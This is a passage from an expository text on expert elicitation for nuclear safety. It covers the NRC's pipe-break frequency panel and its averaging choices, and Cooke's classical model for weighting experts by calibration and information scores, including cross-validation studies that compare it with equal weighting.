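This is less than 3 × 10 = 30 because the analysts treated the two errors as independent, and independent errors are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction. To get a total for the plant, the analysts added up the break frequencies of the pipes and other components. They assumed that if one component broke more often than expected, the others would too, since the same kinds of damage affect many of them.

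Experts can probably judge ratios more easily than frequencies of one in ten million. But an error in a base case carries over to every estimate built on it, including those of all the experts who use that base case.

### What the panel estimated

These are the group's results for pressurized water reactors at the time of the study, per year of plant life:

| Size of break, at least | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
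|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² |
| 1⅝ inches | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 inches | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 inches | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 14 inches | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 31 inches | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

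The mean falls from about one small break in 140 years to one complete break of the largest pipe in 34 million years. The range widens from a factor of about 30 for the smallest breaks to more than 2,000 for the largest. For boiling water reactors, the mean is 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ for breaks of at least 7 inches and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for those of at least 18 inches.

Operating experience can test the panel's estimates only for the smallest breaks. The panel's mean for boiling water reactors was less than 20 percent above the recorded rate. For pressurized water reactors it was twice the recorded rate, which came mostly from ruptured steam generator tubes. The panel's figure for those tubes was close to the record, but its figure for all other small breaks was about five times higher than the record. The experts had reason to go above the record because they expected more failures from a type of corrosion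 cracking that had recently appeared in these reactors.

### Correcting for overconfidence

Before the interviews, the panelists and some of the staff practised on four questions about the number of older American men and their illnesses. They gave ranges that should have contained the true answer 90 percent of the time, but only 206 of the 299 ranges, or 69 percent, did.

The analysts responded by widening the final ranges of panelists who had given relatively narrow ones. This modestly raised the group's means and 95th percentiles. They also tried widening everyone's ranges, but rejected this because it could produce large increases they considered unsupportable.

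The NRC asked two outside specialists to review the analysis. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, doubted that any correction was justified, since people who are overconfident about illness statistics may be well calibrated in their own field, and asking for ratios may reduce overconfidence. The practice questions are weak evidence of how well experts judge pipe failures. But Cooke's space engineers had been badly overconfident about reliability figures from their own field, so expertise does not ensure good calibration. Practice questions about pipe failures would have been a better test.

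### Which average suits a safety rule

The choice of average mattered far more than the correction for overconfidence. The table gives geometric means, so the group's 95th percentile, for instance, is the geometric mean of the experts' 95th percentiles. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that arithmetic averaging gave significantly higher means and 95th percentiles, because the experts' estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. If nine estimates were spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over four orders of magnitude, their arithmetic mean would be 16 times their geometric mean.

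A difference of that size could change the rule. With the published means, the break size with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ is between 3 and 7 inches for both types of reactor. If the same expert answers had produced means that were all ten times higher, it would be between 7 and 14 inches for pressurized water reactors and above 18 inches for boiling water reactors. Plants would then have to be designed for a much larger break.

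Brothers defended the geometric mean on the grounds that most outliers in the pipe study were high and that one person should not determine the group's answer. If five experts put a frequency close to 10⁻⁶ and a sixth puts it at 10⁻⁴, the arithmetic mean is 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ and the geometric mean is 2.25 × 10⁻⁶. The panelists also differed in how much they knew about each question, which weakened the case for an arithmetic mean that counts them all equally. Brothers argued that a lower estimate would avoid needless cost, "assuming the outlier was an anomaly".

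A regulator would need to check that assumption before discounting a high estimate. The staff did present the reasoning behind unusual answers to the whole panel. The experts could then revise their estimates, but most kept them.

The advisory committee objected to averaging percentiles at all. NUREG-1150 and the earthquake studies had averaged the experts' whole distributions, which keeps their disagreement in the result. Suppose one expert's 90 percent range is 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ and another's is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴:

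| Method | Combined 90 percent range |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of each percentile | 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Linear pool of the two distributions | 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two experts disagree completely, yet the first method gives a combined range that is no wider than either expert's own and excludes both of their best estimates. The NRC's analysts reported disagreement separately, as a confidence interval around each group figure. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that these intervals do not provide the single distribution that PRA needs for each frequency.

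The two methods rest on different assumptions about the experts' answers. The analysts treated each answer as the true value multiplied by a random error that was as likely to raise it as to lower it. If so, the geometric mean is the natural estimate, and adding experts makes it more precise. The analysts cited evidence that groups guess almanac facts well, and argued that large pipe breaks were so far outside anyone's experience that the panel was in a similar position to those groups. But engineers who learn from the same leak records and models can all be wrong in the same direction, and adding more of them would not correct that.

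A linear pool instead treats the experts' answers as competing views, any of which could be right. Its mean is the arithmetic average of the experts' means, so it suits a rule that limits mean frequency better than the geometric mean does. It also gives a high estimate more influence, as with Livermore's earthquake curves. In a decision about emergency cooling, that is a reasonable precaution if a sound argument supports the high estimate, but otherwise an expensive mistake. Brothers accepted that no formula suits every case.

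### How the NRC handled the dispute

The draft that the advisory committee saw in December 2004 did not recommend any one set of results. The committee wanted the analysts to revise the draft before the public saw it. It said they should name the distribution they thought best represented the views of the expert community, because most users would know too little about elicitation to choose one. The committee also noticed that some experts had assumed water would escape from both ends of a broken pipe and others from only one, and asked the analysts to correct for this.

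The staff added results from a linear pool, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Availability of Draft Report for Comment* (2005) invited comments on the draft that October. As a compromise with the committee, the final version presents the geometric means, corrected for overconfidence, as a reasonable picture of what the panel knew, but does not recommend them for every purpose. The Commission acknowledged that this put an extra burden on users, but thought users were best placed to judge which results suited their decisions.

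When the staff chose break sizes for the proposed rule, 10 CFR 50.46a, they also considered the results from all the methods, not just the geometric means. This kept the choice of average from determining the break size unnoticed, but it made the final size depend on the staff's judgment as well as the panel's.

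## Weighting experts by test results: Cooke's classical model

The twelve pipe experts practised on questions about older men's health, and the analysts used the results only to widen some of the narrower ranges. Roger Cooke, the Delft mathematician who had tested the space engineers, instead asks experts questions from their own field whose answers he can look up, and gives more weight to those who do well. He calls the method the classical model because it scores an expert in much the same way that classical statistics tests a hypothesis. In the 1990s the European Commission and the NRC ran a joint study that collected the answers the method needs, but then weighted the experts equally. Its data can therefore be used to compare equal weighting with Cooke's method on the same experts.

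### The joint European-American study

NUREG-1150's panels had mostly judged how radioactivity might escape from a reactor. The joint study dealt with what happens next. The NRC's computer program MACCS and its European counterpart, COSYMA, calculate how a radioactive cloud spreads, where it settles, how much of it reaches people's food and lungs, and how many people it harms. According to Goossens, Harper and colleagues (2000), in *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis*, the developers of such programs had supplied most of the probability distributions in earlier uncertainty analyses. In 1991 the two organisations decided to ask specialists instead. They recruited 68 experts, two of whom sat on two panels, and asked them 1,920 questions. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes*, give samples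 from each panel:

| Panel | Experts | Questions | Example of a quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric dispersion | 8 | 77 | Concentration in the middle of the plume, 3 km downwind |
| Deposition | 8 | 87 | Speed at which iodine settles on a meadow |
| Deposited material and its doses | 10 | 505 | Dose inside a building compared with outdoors |
| Food chain: animals | 9 | 80 | Caesium that passes from feed into meat |
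| Food chain: soil and plants | 6 | 244 | Strontium in grain grown on contaminated soil |
| Internal doses | 9 | 332 | Share of swallowed plutonium that enters the blood |
| Early health effects | 10 | 489 | Radiation dose that kills half the people exposed |
| Late health effects | 10 | 106 | Cancer deaths among 100 million people given the same dose |

The procedure was based on NUREG-1150's, and the experts had six to ten weeks to prepare. For each quantity, each expert gave 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles and wrote down their reasons.

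The experts on deposited material relied mostly on measurements made after the Chernobyl accident, and their ranges were fairly narrow. The cancer experts all used data on survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, so their medians were close for most organs, but they differed more about the extremes.

### Asking only about things someone could measure

The project asked only about quantities that someone could in principle measure in an experiment, even if the experiment would be too slow, too expensive or unethical. Many of the numbers that MACCS and COSYMA need are not of this kind. For example, both programs describe the width of a plume, σ, at a distance *x* from the reactor as

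σ(*x*) = *a* *x*^*b*

Scientists choose *a* and *b* to fit measurements of tracers released into the air. Cooke and Goossens (1999) point out in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* that dispersion experts know plume widths but have no intuition for *a*, whose unit is metres to the power 1 − *b*. The interviewers therefore asked for the width at several distances, and the analysts calculated *a* and *b* from the answers. Suppose an expert expects a width of 100 metres at 1 km and 700 metres at 10 km. Only *b* ≈ 0.85 and *a* ≈ 0.29 fit both widths. The calculation is much harder when experts give full distributions instead of single widths, because the analysts need a joint distribution for *a* and *b* that reproduces all the experts' quantiles as closely as possible.

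The rule also meant that experts did not have to believe in the programs' models. COSYMA's soil model divides the ground into five layers and uses coefficients for how fast material moves between them. The institutes that had built such models could not supply anyone able to state their uncertainty about these coefficients. But experts could estimate how long half of a deposit would take to sink below a given depth.

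Neither a degree of belief nor a long-run frequency is directly observable, so Cooke and Goossens advise against asking experts how uncertain they are about the probability of an event. They recommend describing, for example, a million motor-driven pumps of a certain power and asking how many would fail within 1,000 hours of continuous running. The expert's distribution for that number, divided by a million, describes her uncertainty about the failure rate. NUREG-1150's experts had given distributions over the probability that a pipe would break, which goes against this advice. Asking for a count makes the question clearer, but rare events are still hard to check because nobody will ever observe a million reactors.

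Experts often want to know more before they answer. If a question specifies how much of the sky is cloudy, an expert may ask whether the clouds are high or low, since this affects how much sunlight reaches the ground. The interviewer replies that nobody knows, and that the expert's range should allow for both. Without this instruction, experts who seem to disagree might be answering different questions.

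### Questions with known answers

The classical model depends on calibration questions about measurable quantities in the experts' field. Analysts can compare an expert's answers with the true values, which they know or will soon learn but the expert does not. Goossens and Cooke argue that such questions should exist wherever expert judgment is appropriate. For example, experts assessing a plume at 50 km could be tested against measurements taken at 1 km.

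Cooke and Goossens consider predictions from the experts' own field the best calibration questions, though they are the hardest to find. Existing but unfamiliar measurements from a neighbouring field are easier to find but less relevant. General knowledge questions are unsuitable. In one experiment, teachers at a technical school gave better calibrated and more informative answers than their students on technical questions, but not on general knowledge.

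For dry deposition, the joint study used 14 settling speeds measured under conditions that did not exactly match those in the main questions. The cancer panel's calibration questions were about the next follow-up of the Japanese survivors. Those results were not due until 2001, so the 1999 guide could not score that panel.

Test questions can fail even when they come from the right field. In an early study of space debris, Cooke's group asked experts how many tracked fragments had entered orbit in particular years. The experts had no relevant knowledge of individual years and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied randomly. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, count this as an unsuccessful choice of questions. Someone must therefore judge whether doing well on the test is relevant to the real questions. In 1999, Cooke and Goossens said they had no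 direct proof that it is.

### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, 5 percent of true values should fall below her 5 percent quantile, 45 percent between that and her median, 45 percent between her median and her 95 percent quantile, and 5 percent above it. The expected shares are thus

*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

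After *N* calibration questions, the analyst counts how many true values fell in each interval and divides by *N* to get the observed shares *s*. The relative information measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ ÷ *p*ᵢ)

It is zero if the two match exactly, and an interval with no true values adds nothing to the sum. If the expert is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, 2*N* *I*(*s*, *p*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard distribution for testing whether counts fit a prediction. Her calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable is at least as large as the value she got:

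*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* *I*(*s*, *p*))

Suppose Expert X answers ten questions, and the true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across her intervals. Then

*I* = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.044

and 2 × 10 × 0.044 ≈ 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because half a true value cannot fall in each outer interval. The same calculation for two other experts gives:

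| Expert | True values in the four intervals | *I*(*s*, *p*) | 2*N* *I*(*s*, *p*) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Y | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| Z | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 1.4 | 27 | 0.000005 |

Z's 90 percent ranges missed eight of the ten true values. One-sided errors also lower the score. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values would still score only 0.02 if nine of those values were above her medians.

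X's score of 0.83 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83 percent of the time, not that X has an 83 percent chance of being well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as Y about one time in ten, so much of the gap between X and Y could be luck. Z's result could hardly be luck. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but considers ten a reasonable compromise because differences within real panels are usually large and more questions would burden the experts.

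### The information score and the weights

An expert could be well calibrated but of little use. If she always gave the average of past measurements and a very wide range, her ranges might contain the truth as often as they should without distinguishing one case from another. The model therefore also rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, and extends it a little at both ends, usually by 10 percent. The information score compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over this whole interval:

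*K* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ ÷ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the fraction of the whole interval that lies in the expert's *i*th interval. The analyst averages this score over the questions. If experts think about a quantity in orders of magnitude, the analyst applies the formula on a logarithmic scale.

On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 gets an information score of 1.15. An expert who gives 49, 50 and 51 gets 3.2. The second range is a tenth as wide, but its score is less than three times as high. The formula does not use the true values, so an expert can raise her information score just by giving a narrower range.

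The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off α:

*w* = *C* × *K* if *C* ≥ α, and *w* = 0 otherwise

Suppose Y gave narrower ranges than X, and Z gave the narrowest:

| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 85% |
| Y | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 15% |
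| Z | 0.000005 | 2.0 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |

With a cut-off of 0.05, Z's weight is exactly zero. The last step is a linear pool of the experts' distributions *f*, using these weights:

*f*(pool) = Σ *w*ₑ *f*ₑ ÷ Σ *w*ₑ

The sums run over the experts *e*. If X, Y and Z give probabilities of 10, 20 and 90 percent that a plume will exceed some concentration, equal weighting gives 40 percent and performance weighting about 12 percent.

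Cooke wanted calibration to count for more than informativeness, because otherwise an expert could make up for being wrong by sounding certain. Within a panel, calibration scores typically vary by a factor of 10,000 and information scores by less than a factor of 3. Calibration therefore largely determines the product of the two scores, and informativeness mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated. Expert Z would need an information score of about 160,000 to match expert X's weight.

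In a common variation, the analyst weights each expert using her information score on the question at hand instead of her average score. An expert who knows little about a question can then reduce her own weight for that question by giving a wide range.

To set the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, calculates the pool for each and scores it as if it were another expert. The analyst then chooses the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke notes that this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. To keep more experts, the analyst can fix the cut-off at 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert gets some weight.

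### What a proper scoring rule secures

If test scores determine influence, experts may try to improve their scores by misreporting what they believe. Suppose an expert gives three possible outcomes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and her score will be the probability she stated for the outcome that occurs. If she reports honestly, she expects

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38

If she instead claims to be certain of the first outcome, her expected score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an expert gets her highest expected score only by stating her true beliefs.

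Cooke argues that the proper scoring rules statisticians have long had for single questions are poor tools for weighting experts. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50 percent chance of heads. A rule that scores every toss separately and then combines the scores would give her the same score for 100 heads in a row as for 50 heads and 50 tails, although the first result is strong evidence against her. The classical model avoids this by scoring the whole set of answers together. Cooke proved that, with the cut-off, its weights are strictly proper in the long run, which means that over many questions an expert maximises her expected weight only by giving quantiles that match her beliefs. The proof assumes that she treats the questions as independent, and a test with ten questions only approximates the long run.

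An analyst could ignore these rules and choose whichever weights gave the pool the best score. Cooke and Goossens found that such weights often do not reflect how well the individual experts did. In a study of Dutch office rents, pooling the best calibrated property manager with the third best would have scored higher than the best alone or the best with the second. The third-best manager would then have had weight while the second-best had none. The cut-off prevents this, because anyone who scores higher on calibration than an included expert must be included too.

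The rule rewards honest answers only on the questions it scores. An expert who recognised the calibration questions could answer them honestly to earn a high weight, then slant her answers to the others, which nobody can check. Cooke and Goossens say that interviewers need not reveal which questions are used for calibration, and withholding this makes the strategy harder.

### Political and rational consensus

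The joint study collected answers to calibration questions but did not use them in its published distributions. Goossens and Cooke describe equal weighting as a "programmatic decision". The project was not meant to compare weighting methods, and its managers wanted the results to include different ways of modelling the same process.

In 2008 Cooke and Goossens related this choice to three possible goals of an elicitation. A census surveys the views in a field, and they describe SSHAC's aim of representing the whole technical community as a census. A political consensus gives each interested group the same number of experts and the same weight, and they put the joint study in this category. A rational consensus requires everyone involved to agree on a method before they know its result.

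Cooke and Goossens argue that governments cannot avoid the problem by finding disinterested experts, because experts have jobs, mortgages and reputations, and would disagree even if they had no interests at all. If experts' views tend to match those of their employers, equal representation may give more votes to an industry that funds more institutes.

They set four conditions for a method that could support a rational consensus. Reviewers must be able to check the data and reproduce the results. Analysts must test the experts' numbers against measurements. The method must encourage experts to say what they believe, and nobody may judge an expert before the test. A party that agrees to such a method and later rejects the result must show that the method violated a further condition that nobody had mentioned.

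This is a strict standard. A government could accept all four conditions and still doubt that questions about settling speeds in one experiment can identify who understands a real accident. It would have to raise that doubt before committing itself, possibly without having seen the calibration questions. Cooke and Goossens claim only that their conditions are necessary, so there could be others.

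Equal weighting made some of the joint study's distributions very wide. For the speed at which iodine settles on a meadow, the pooled 90 percent range ran from 0.0095 to 20.8 cm per second, a factor of about 2,200. The range stayed narrow where the experts had good data and agreed. For the whole-body dose that would kill half of those exposed at a very high dose rate, it ran from 2.2 to 4.5 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation.

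The cancer panel's pooled median was about 10 eventual deaths for every 100 people given 1 gray within a minute, with a 90 percent range of 3.5 to 28.5. COSYMA had used 5, and three scientific bodies had published estimates between 8 and 12. Cooke and Goossens warn that the spread between such best estimates does not measure their uncertainty.

### What performance weighting gave instead

Cooke and Goossens used the calibration questions to compare the two methods. They scored dry and wet deposition separately and gave no scores for the panel on deposited material.

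| Subject | Calibration questions | Calibration, performance weights | Calibration, equal weights | Information, performance weights | Information, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Dry deposition | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| Wet deposition | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| Animals | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2.70 | 1.78 |
| Soil and plants | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
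| Internal doses | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Early health effects | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The performance-weighted pool was more informative in every case and better calibrated in all but soil and plants. But these comparisons favour it, because the same questions both set the weights and tested the result. The calibration scores of different panels are also hard to compare, since a test with more questions detects smaller errors.

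Cooke and Goossens thought the equal-weight results for dispersion, animals and internal doses were good enough for someone who put political consensus first, but they saw strong evidence against equal weights for deposition and early health effects.

Most of the individual scores were poor. Of the 47 that Cooke and Goossens list, 38 were 0.01 or lower, although the experts were internationally recognised in their fields. Pools often did much better than their members. Each of the seven experts who were scored on early health effects got 0.0001, but their equal-weight pool got 0.07. A pool covers the ranges of several experts, so its range is wider than most of theirs, which partly makes up for their overconfidence. The early health effects pool was also less informative than any of its seven members.

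The dispersion panel shows performance weighting at its best. With a calibration cut-off of 0.02, three of the eight experts received weight, roughly 68, 21 and 11 percent on average. Their individual calibration scores were 0.13, 0.03 and 0.02, but their weighted combination scored 0.90.

For dry deposition, the method gave all the weight to one expert, who scored 0.52. None of the other seven scored above 0.001. Thirteen of the 14 measured speeds were above the equal-weight pool's medians, so most of the panel seems to have underestimated them. Unlike equal weighting, performance weighting can correct an error that most experts share, provided at least one expert avoids it.

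Relying on one person is risky, though. When Cooke and Goossens left this expert out, the new pool's calibration score fell to 0.05, and its distributions differed from the originals about as much as the experts differed among themselves. They called the robustness of this result marginal. The method also selected a single expert for the animal questions, but leaving that expert out lowered the score only from 0.75 to 0.64.

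Sponsors sometimes object to giving respected experts no weight. Cooke and Goossens answer that these experts' knowledge still has value, because the remaining experts have already contributed it, and that an excluded expert's written reasons stay in the record. This answer is more convincing for the animal panel than for dry deposition, where the result depended heavily on which experts remained. An excluded expert may also have noticed something that the calibration questions did not cover, such as the flaws in steam generator tubes that only one of three NUREG-1150 experts considered.

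Neither weighting method worked for the soil and plants panel. The four experts who were scored each got 0.0001, as did both pools. Adjusting the pools' scores to the equivalent of a ten-question test raised them only to 0.04 for performance weights and 0.01 for equal weights. Cooke and Goossens reanalysed the data, found no satisfactory explanation, and put the failure down to the small panel and "bad luck". They concluded that the test did not support the desired confidence in the panel's results. Users of the panel's 244 distributions would not have had this warning without the calibration questions.

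## Whether performance weighting predicts better than equal weighting

The soil and plants panel showed that calibration questions can help users spot poor judgments. It is harder to show that they identify which experts to trust on other questions. Cooke and Goossens made this testable in 2008 by publishing the TU Delft database, which contains data from 45 studies that had used the classical model, including the joint European-American one. The panels in these studies had 4 to 77 experts, who answered 5 to 55 calibration questions.

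*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) added 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Their subjects include Asian carp in Lake Erie, volcanic eruptions, airport safety and underground gas pipes (Cooke, 2016, *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*).

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, scored 320 experts and found that most were poorly calibrated. Only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Roughly four panels in five had at least one expert above the threshold, but reputation is a poor guide to who that is. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications but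 not performance.

### Clemen's objection

On the calibration questions themselves, performance weighting had a higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) than equal weighting in 31 or 32 of the 33 studies, depending on whether the weights varied from question to question. Its score was typically more than three times as high.

As in the joint study, the comparison is circular because it tests the weights on the same questions used to set them. Suppose eight experts are all perfectly calibrated and make unrelated errors. With many questions, each expert's calibration score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of the eight scores will average 8/9, or 0.89, by chance, but the expert who earned it will average 0.5 on new questions.

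Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. Economists already knew that a simple average of forecasts is hard to beat, partly because weights estimated from a few past cases contain errors. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, wrote that Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund that stock market gurus never seem to beat.

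Clemen also asked whether the method encourages experts to answer each question honestly. Cooke defended his case against scoring questions one at a time with an example. Two imaginary forecasters give the same mix of rain probabilities over 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is not, because it never rains when she gives a probability below 50 percent and always rains when she gives a higher one. A standard scoring rule gives the second forecaster the higher score, 0.835 to 0.665, although her probabilities are badly wrong. But someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would also prefer her, so the example supports Cooke's rule only for users who need the probabilities themselves to be right, as risk analysts do.

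### Splitting the calibration questions

The best test would compare performance weighting with equal weighting on the questions each study was meant to answer, but researchers later observed the answers in only 2 of the 45 older studies and none of the 33 newer ones. They therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the calibration questions (the training set) and comparing the two methods on the rest (the test set).

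Clemen left out one question at a time and predicted it with weights based on the others. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads, another gives it 20 percent, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the weights depend on how well each expert's probabilities fit the tosses, the two experts count equally and the pool gives tails a 50 percent chance. Without one of the tails, the remaining tosses fit the first expert four times as well, so she gets four fifths of the weight. The pool's probability for the missing tail is then

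0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The same happens each time a toss is left out, so over all ten tosses the pool looks almost 90 times ((0.5 ÷ 0.32)¹⁰) worse than it should.

The classical model's weights shift when a question is removed. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) shows that, in the joint study's dispersion panel, leaving out one of 23 questions could move the leading expert's weight from 77 percent to as little as 41 or as much as 100 percent. This helps explain the poor results of leave-one-out tests. It also means the weights depend heavily on which questions the analyst chose.

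Cooke took 13 studies with at least 16 calibration questions each and split each study's questions in half. He set the weights on each half and tested them on the other, and performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Some of these wins meant little, such as the two for soil and plants, where neither method's calibration score was above 0.001. Performance weighting lost both comparisons for wet deposition. On one half of those questions, its calibration score was 0.0001, against 0.11 for equal weighting, although it had done far better when tested on the same questions used to set the weights.

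Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of each study's questions, which is 1,022 splits for a study with ten questions. They divided some large studies into parts with the same experts, so their 62 results were not all independent. When Colson and Cooke removed those studies and any that overlapped with their own, performance weighting predicted better than equal weighting in 31 of the remaining 40.

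For their 33 studies, Colson and Cooke preferred to set the weights using 80 percent of the questions and test them on the other 20 percent. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies, including those 33.

| Split | Comparisons | Wins for performance weighting | Chance of at least as many wins if the methods were equally good |
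|---|---|---|---|
| One question left out at a time | 14 | 9 | 21% |
| Halves | 26 | 20 | 0.1% |
| Every possible split | 62 | 45 | 0.02% |
| 80 percent for training | 33 | 26 | 0.1% |
| 80 percent for training, more studies | 49 | 42 | 0.00002% |

The last column treats the comparisons as independent, which overstates the evidence in the second and third rows.

In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) left out one question at a time in 40 studies and found no significant difference between performance weighting and equal weighting, although their earlier analysis of 28 studies had favoured performance weighting. Colson and Cooke point out that this procedure is biased and that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ greatly from the published ones. Most of the evaluations that favour performance weighting come from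 Cooke and his collaborators, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

### Narrower ranges, weaker calibration

On fresh questions, performance weighting does better than equal weighting because it gives narrower ranges. Its average calibration score on the test questions in the 49 studies was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. But its information score in the 33 studies was about twice as high, which means its ranges were roughly half as wide. Cooke and colleagues regard this as a large gain in information for a modest loss in calibration.

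Small test sets make the loss look smaller than it is. Most of the 33 studies had ten calibration questions, which leaves two for the test. The table compares a perfectly calibrated pool with one whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time, assuming the overconfident pool has twice the information score. The ten-question averages come from Cooke's simulations, and the two-question averages follow from the scoring formula.

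| Test questions | Average calibration score, perfect pool | Average calibration score, overconfident pool | The same, doubled for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The overconfident pool scores better when there are two test questions but clearly worse when there are ten. Halving the ranges of a perfectly calibrated pool would have about this effect, so an analyst can score better under the 80 percent split by making good ranges too narrow.

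In 2013 Cooke recommended at least eight test questions, and preferably nine. Colson and Cooke chose larger training sets because weights based on a few questions are unstable, and they note that both methods are given the same weak test. When they averaged over training sets of every size, performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 23 of the 33 studies instead of 26, so it still has an advantage, but a smaller one. The advantage also matters less to a safety analyst, who usually worries most that a range is too narrow, as in WASH-1400.

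Performance weighting that does well on an analyst's own calibration questions may not do well on other questions. In a study of surgical procedures, it beat equal weighting by 0.61 to 0.36 on the full set of questions, but on the test questions its combined score was less than half that of equal weighting. Colson and Cooke found that the number of experts or questions did not predict how well performance weights would do on test questions. The best expert's calibration score was a better predictor, so the method works best when at least one panel member states uncertainty accurately.

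### Could the differences between experts be luck?

If experts' scores differ only by luck, performance weights don't reflect real differences in skill. Cooke and colleagues tested for this by shuffling each panel's answers. For each question, they randomly assigned the real answers to the same number of imaginary experts, so one imaginary expert might get Expert C's answer to the first question and Expert A's to the second. This keeps every answer but no longer groups the answers by the person who gave them.

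Researchers shuffled the answers among the experts in each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have been higher than 95 percent of the shuffled ones in two or three panels. This happened in 20. The researchers estimate that luck could account for the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

Some experts are therefore consistently better than others at calibration questions, but this may have little to do with how well they know the subject. Someone who always gives very narrow ranges will do badly throughout, however much she knows. That habit would probably carry over to the real questions, whereas knowledge of one topic might not help with another.

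The test also does not show that ten or fifteen questions are enough to identify the best expert. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100 percent. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

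### Whether the gain is worth the effort

Asking experts for ranges improves a single best estimate more than weighting the experts by performance does. In one American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the correct answer was 200. Pooling their whole distributions gave a median close to 200 with either equal or performance weights. Across 570 such questions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool, so switching from equal to performance weights reduced the typical error by just over a tenth.

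Performance weighting can change the ranges more than the medians. Nine experts estimated the damage that invasive species had done to fishing and water supplies in the Great Lakes, and performance weighting gave seven of them no weight. The medians were similar under both methods, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34 percent wider.

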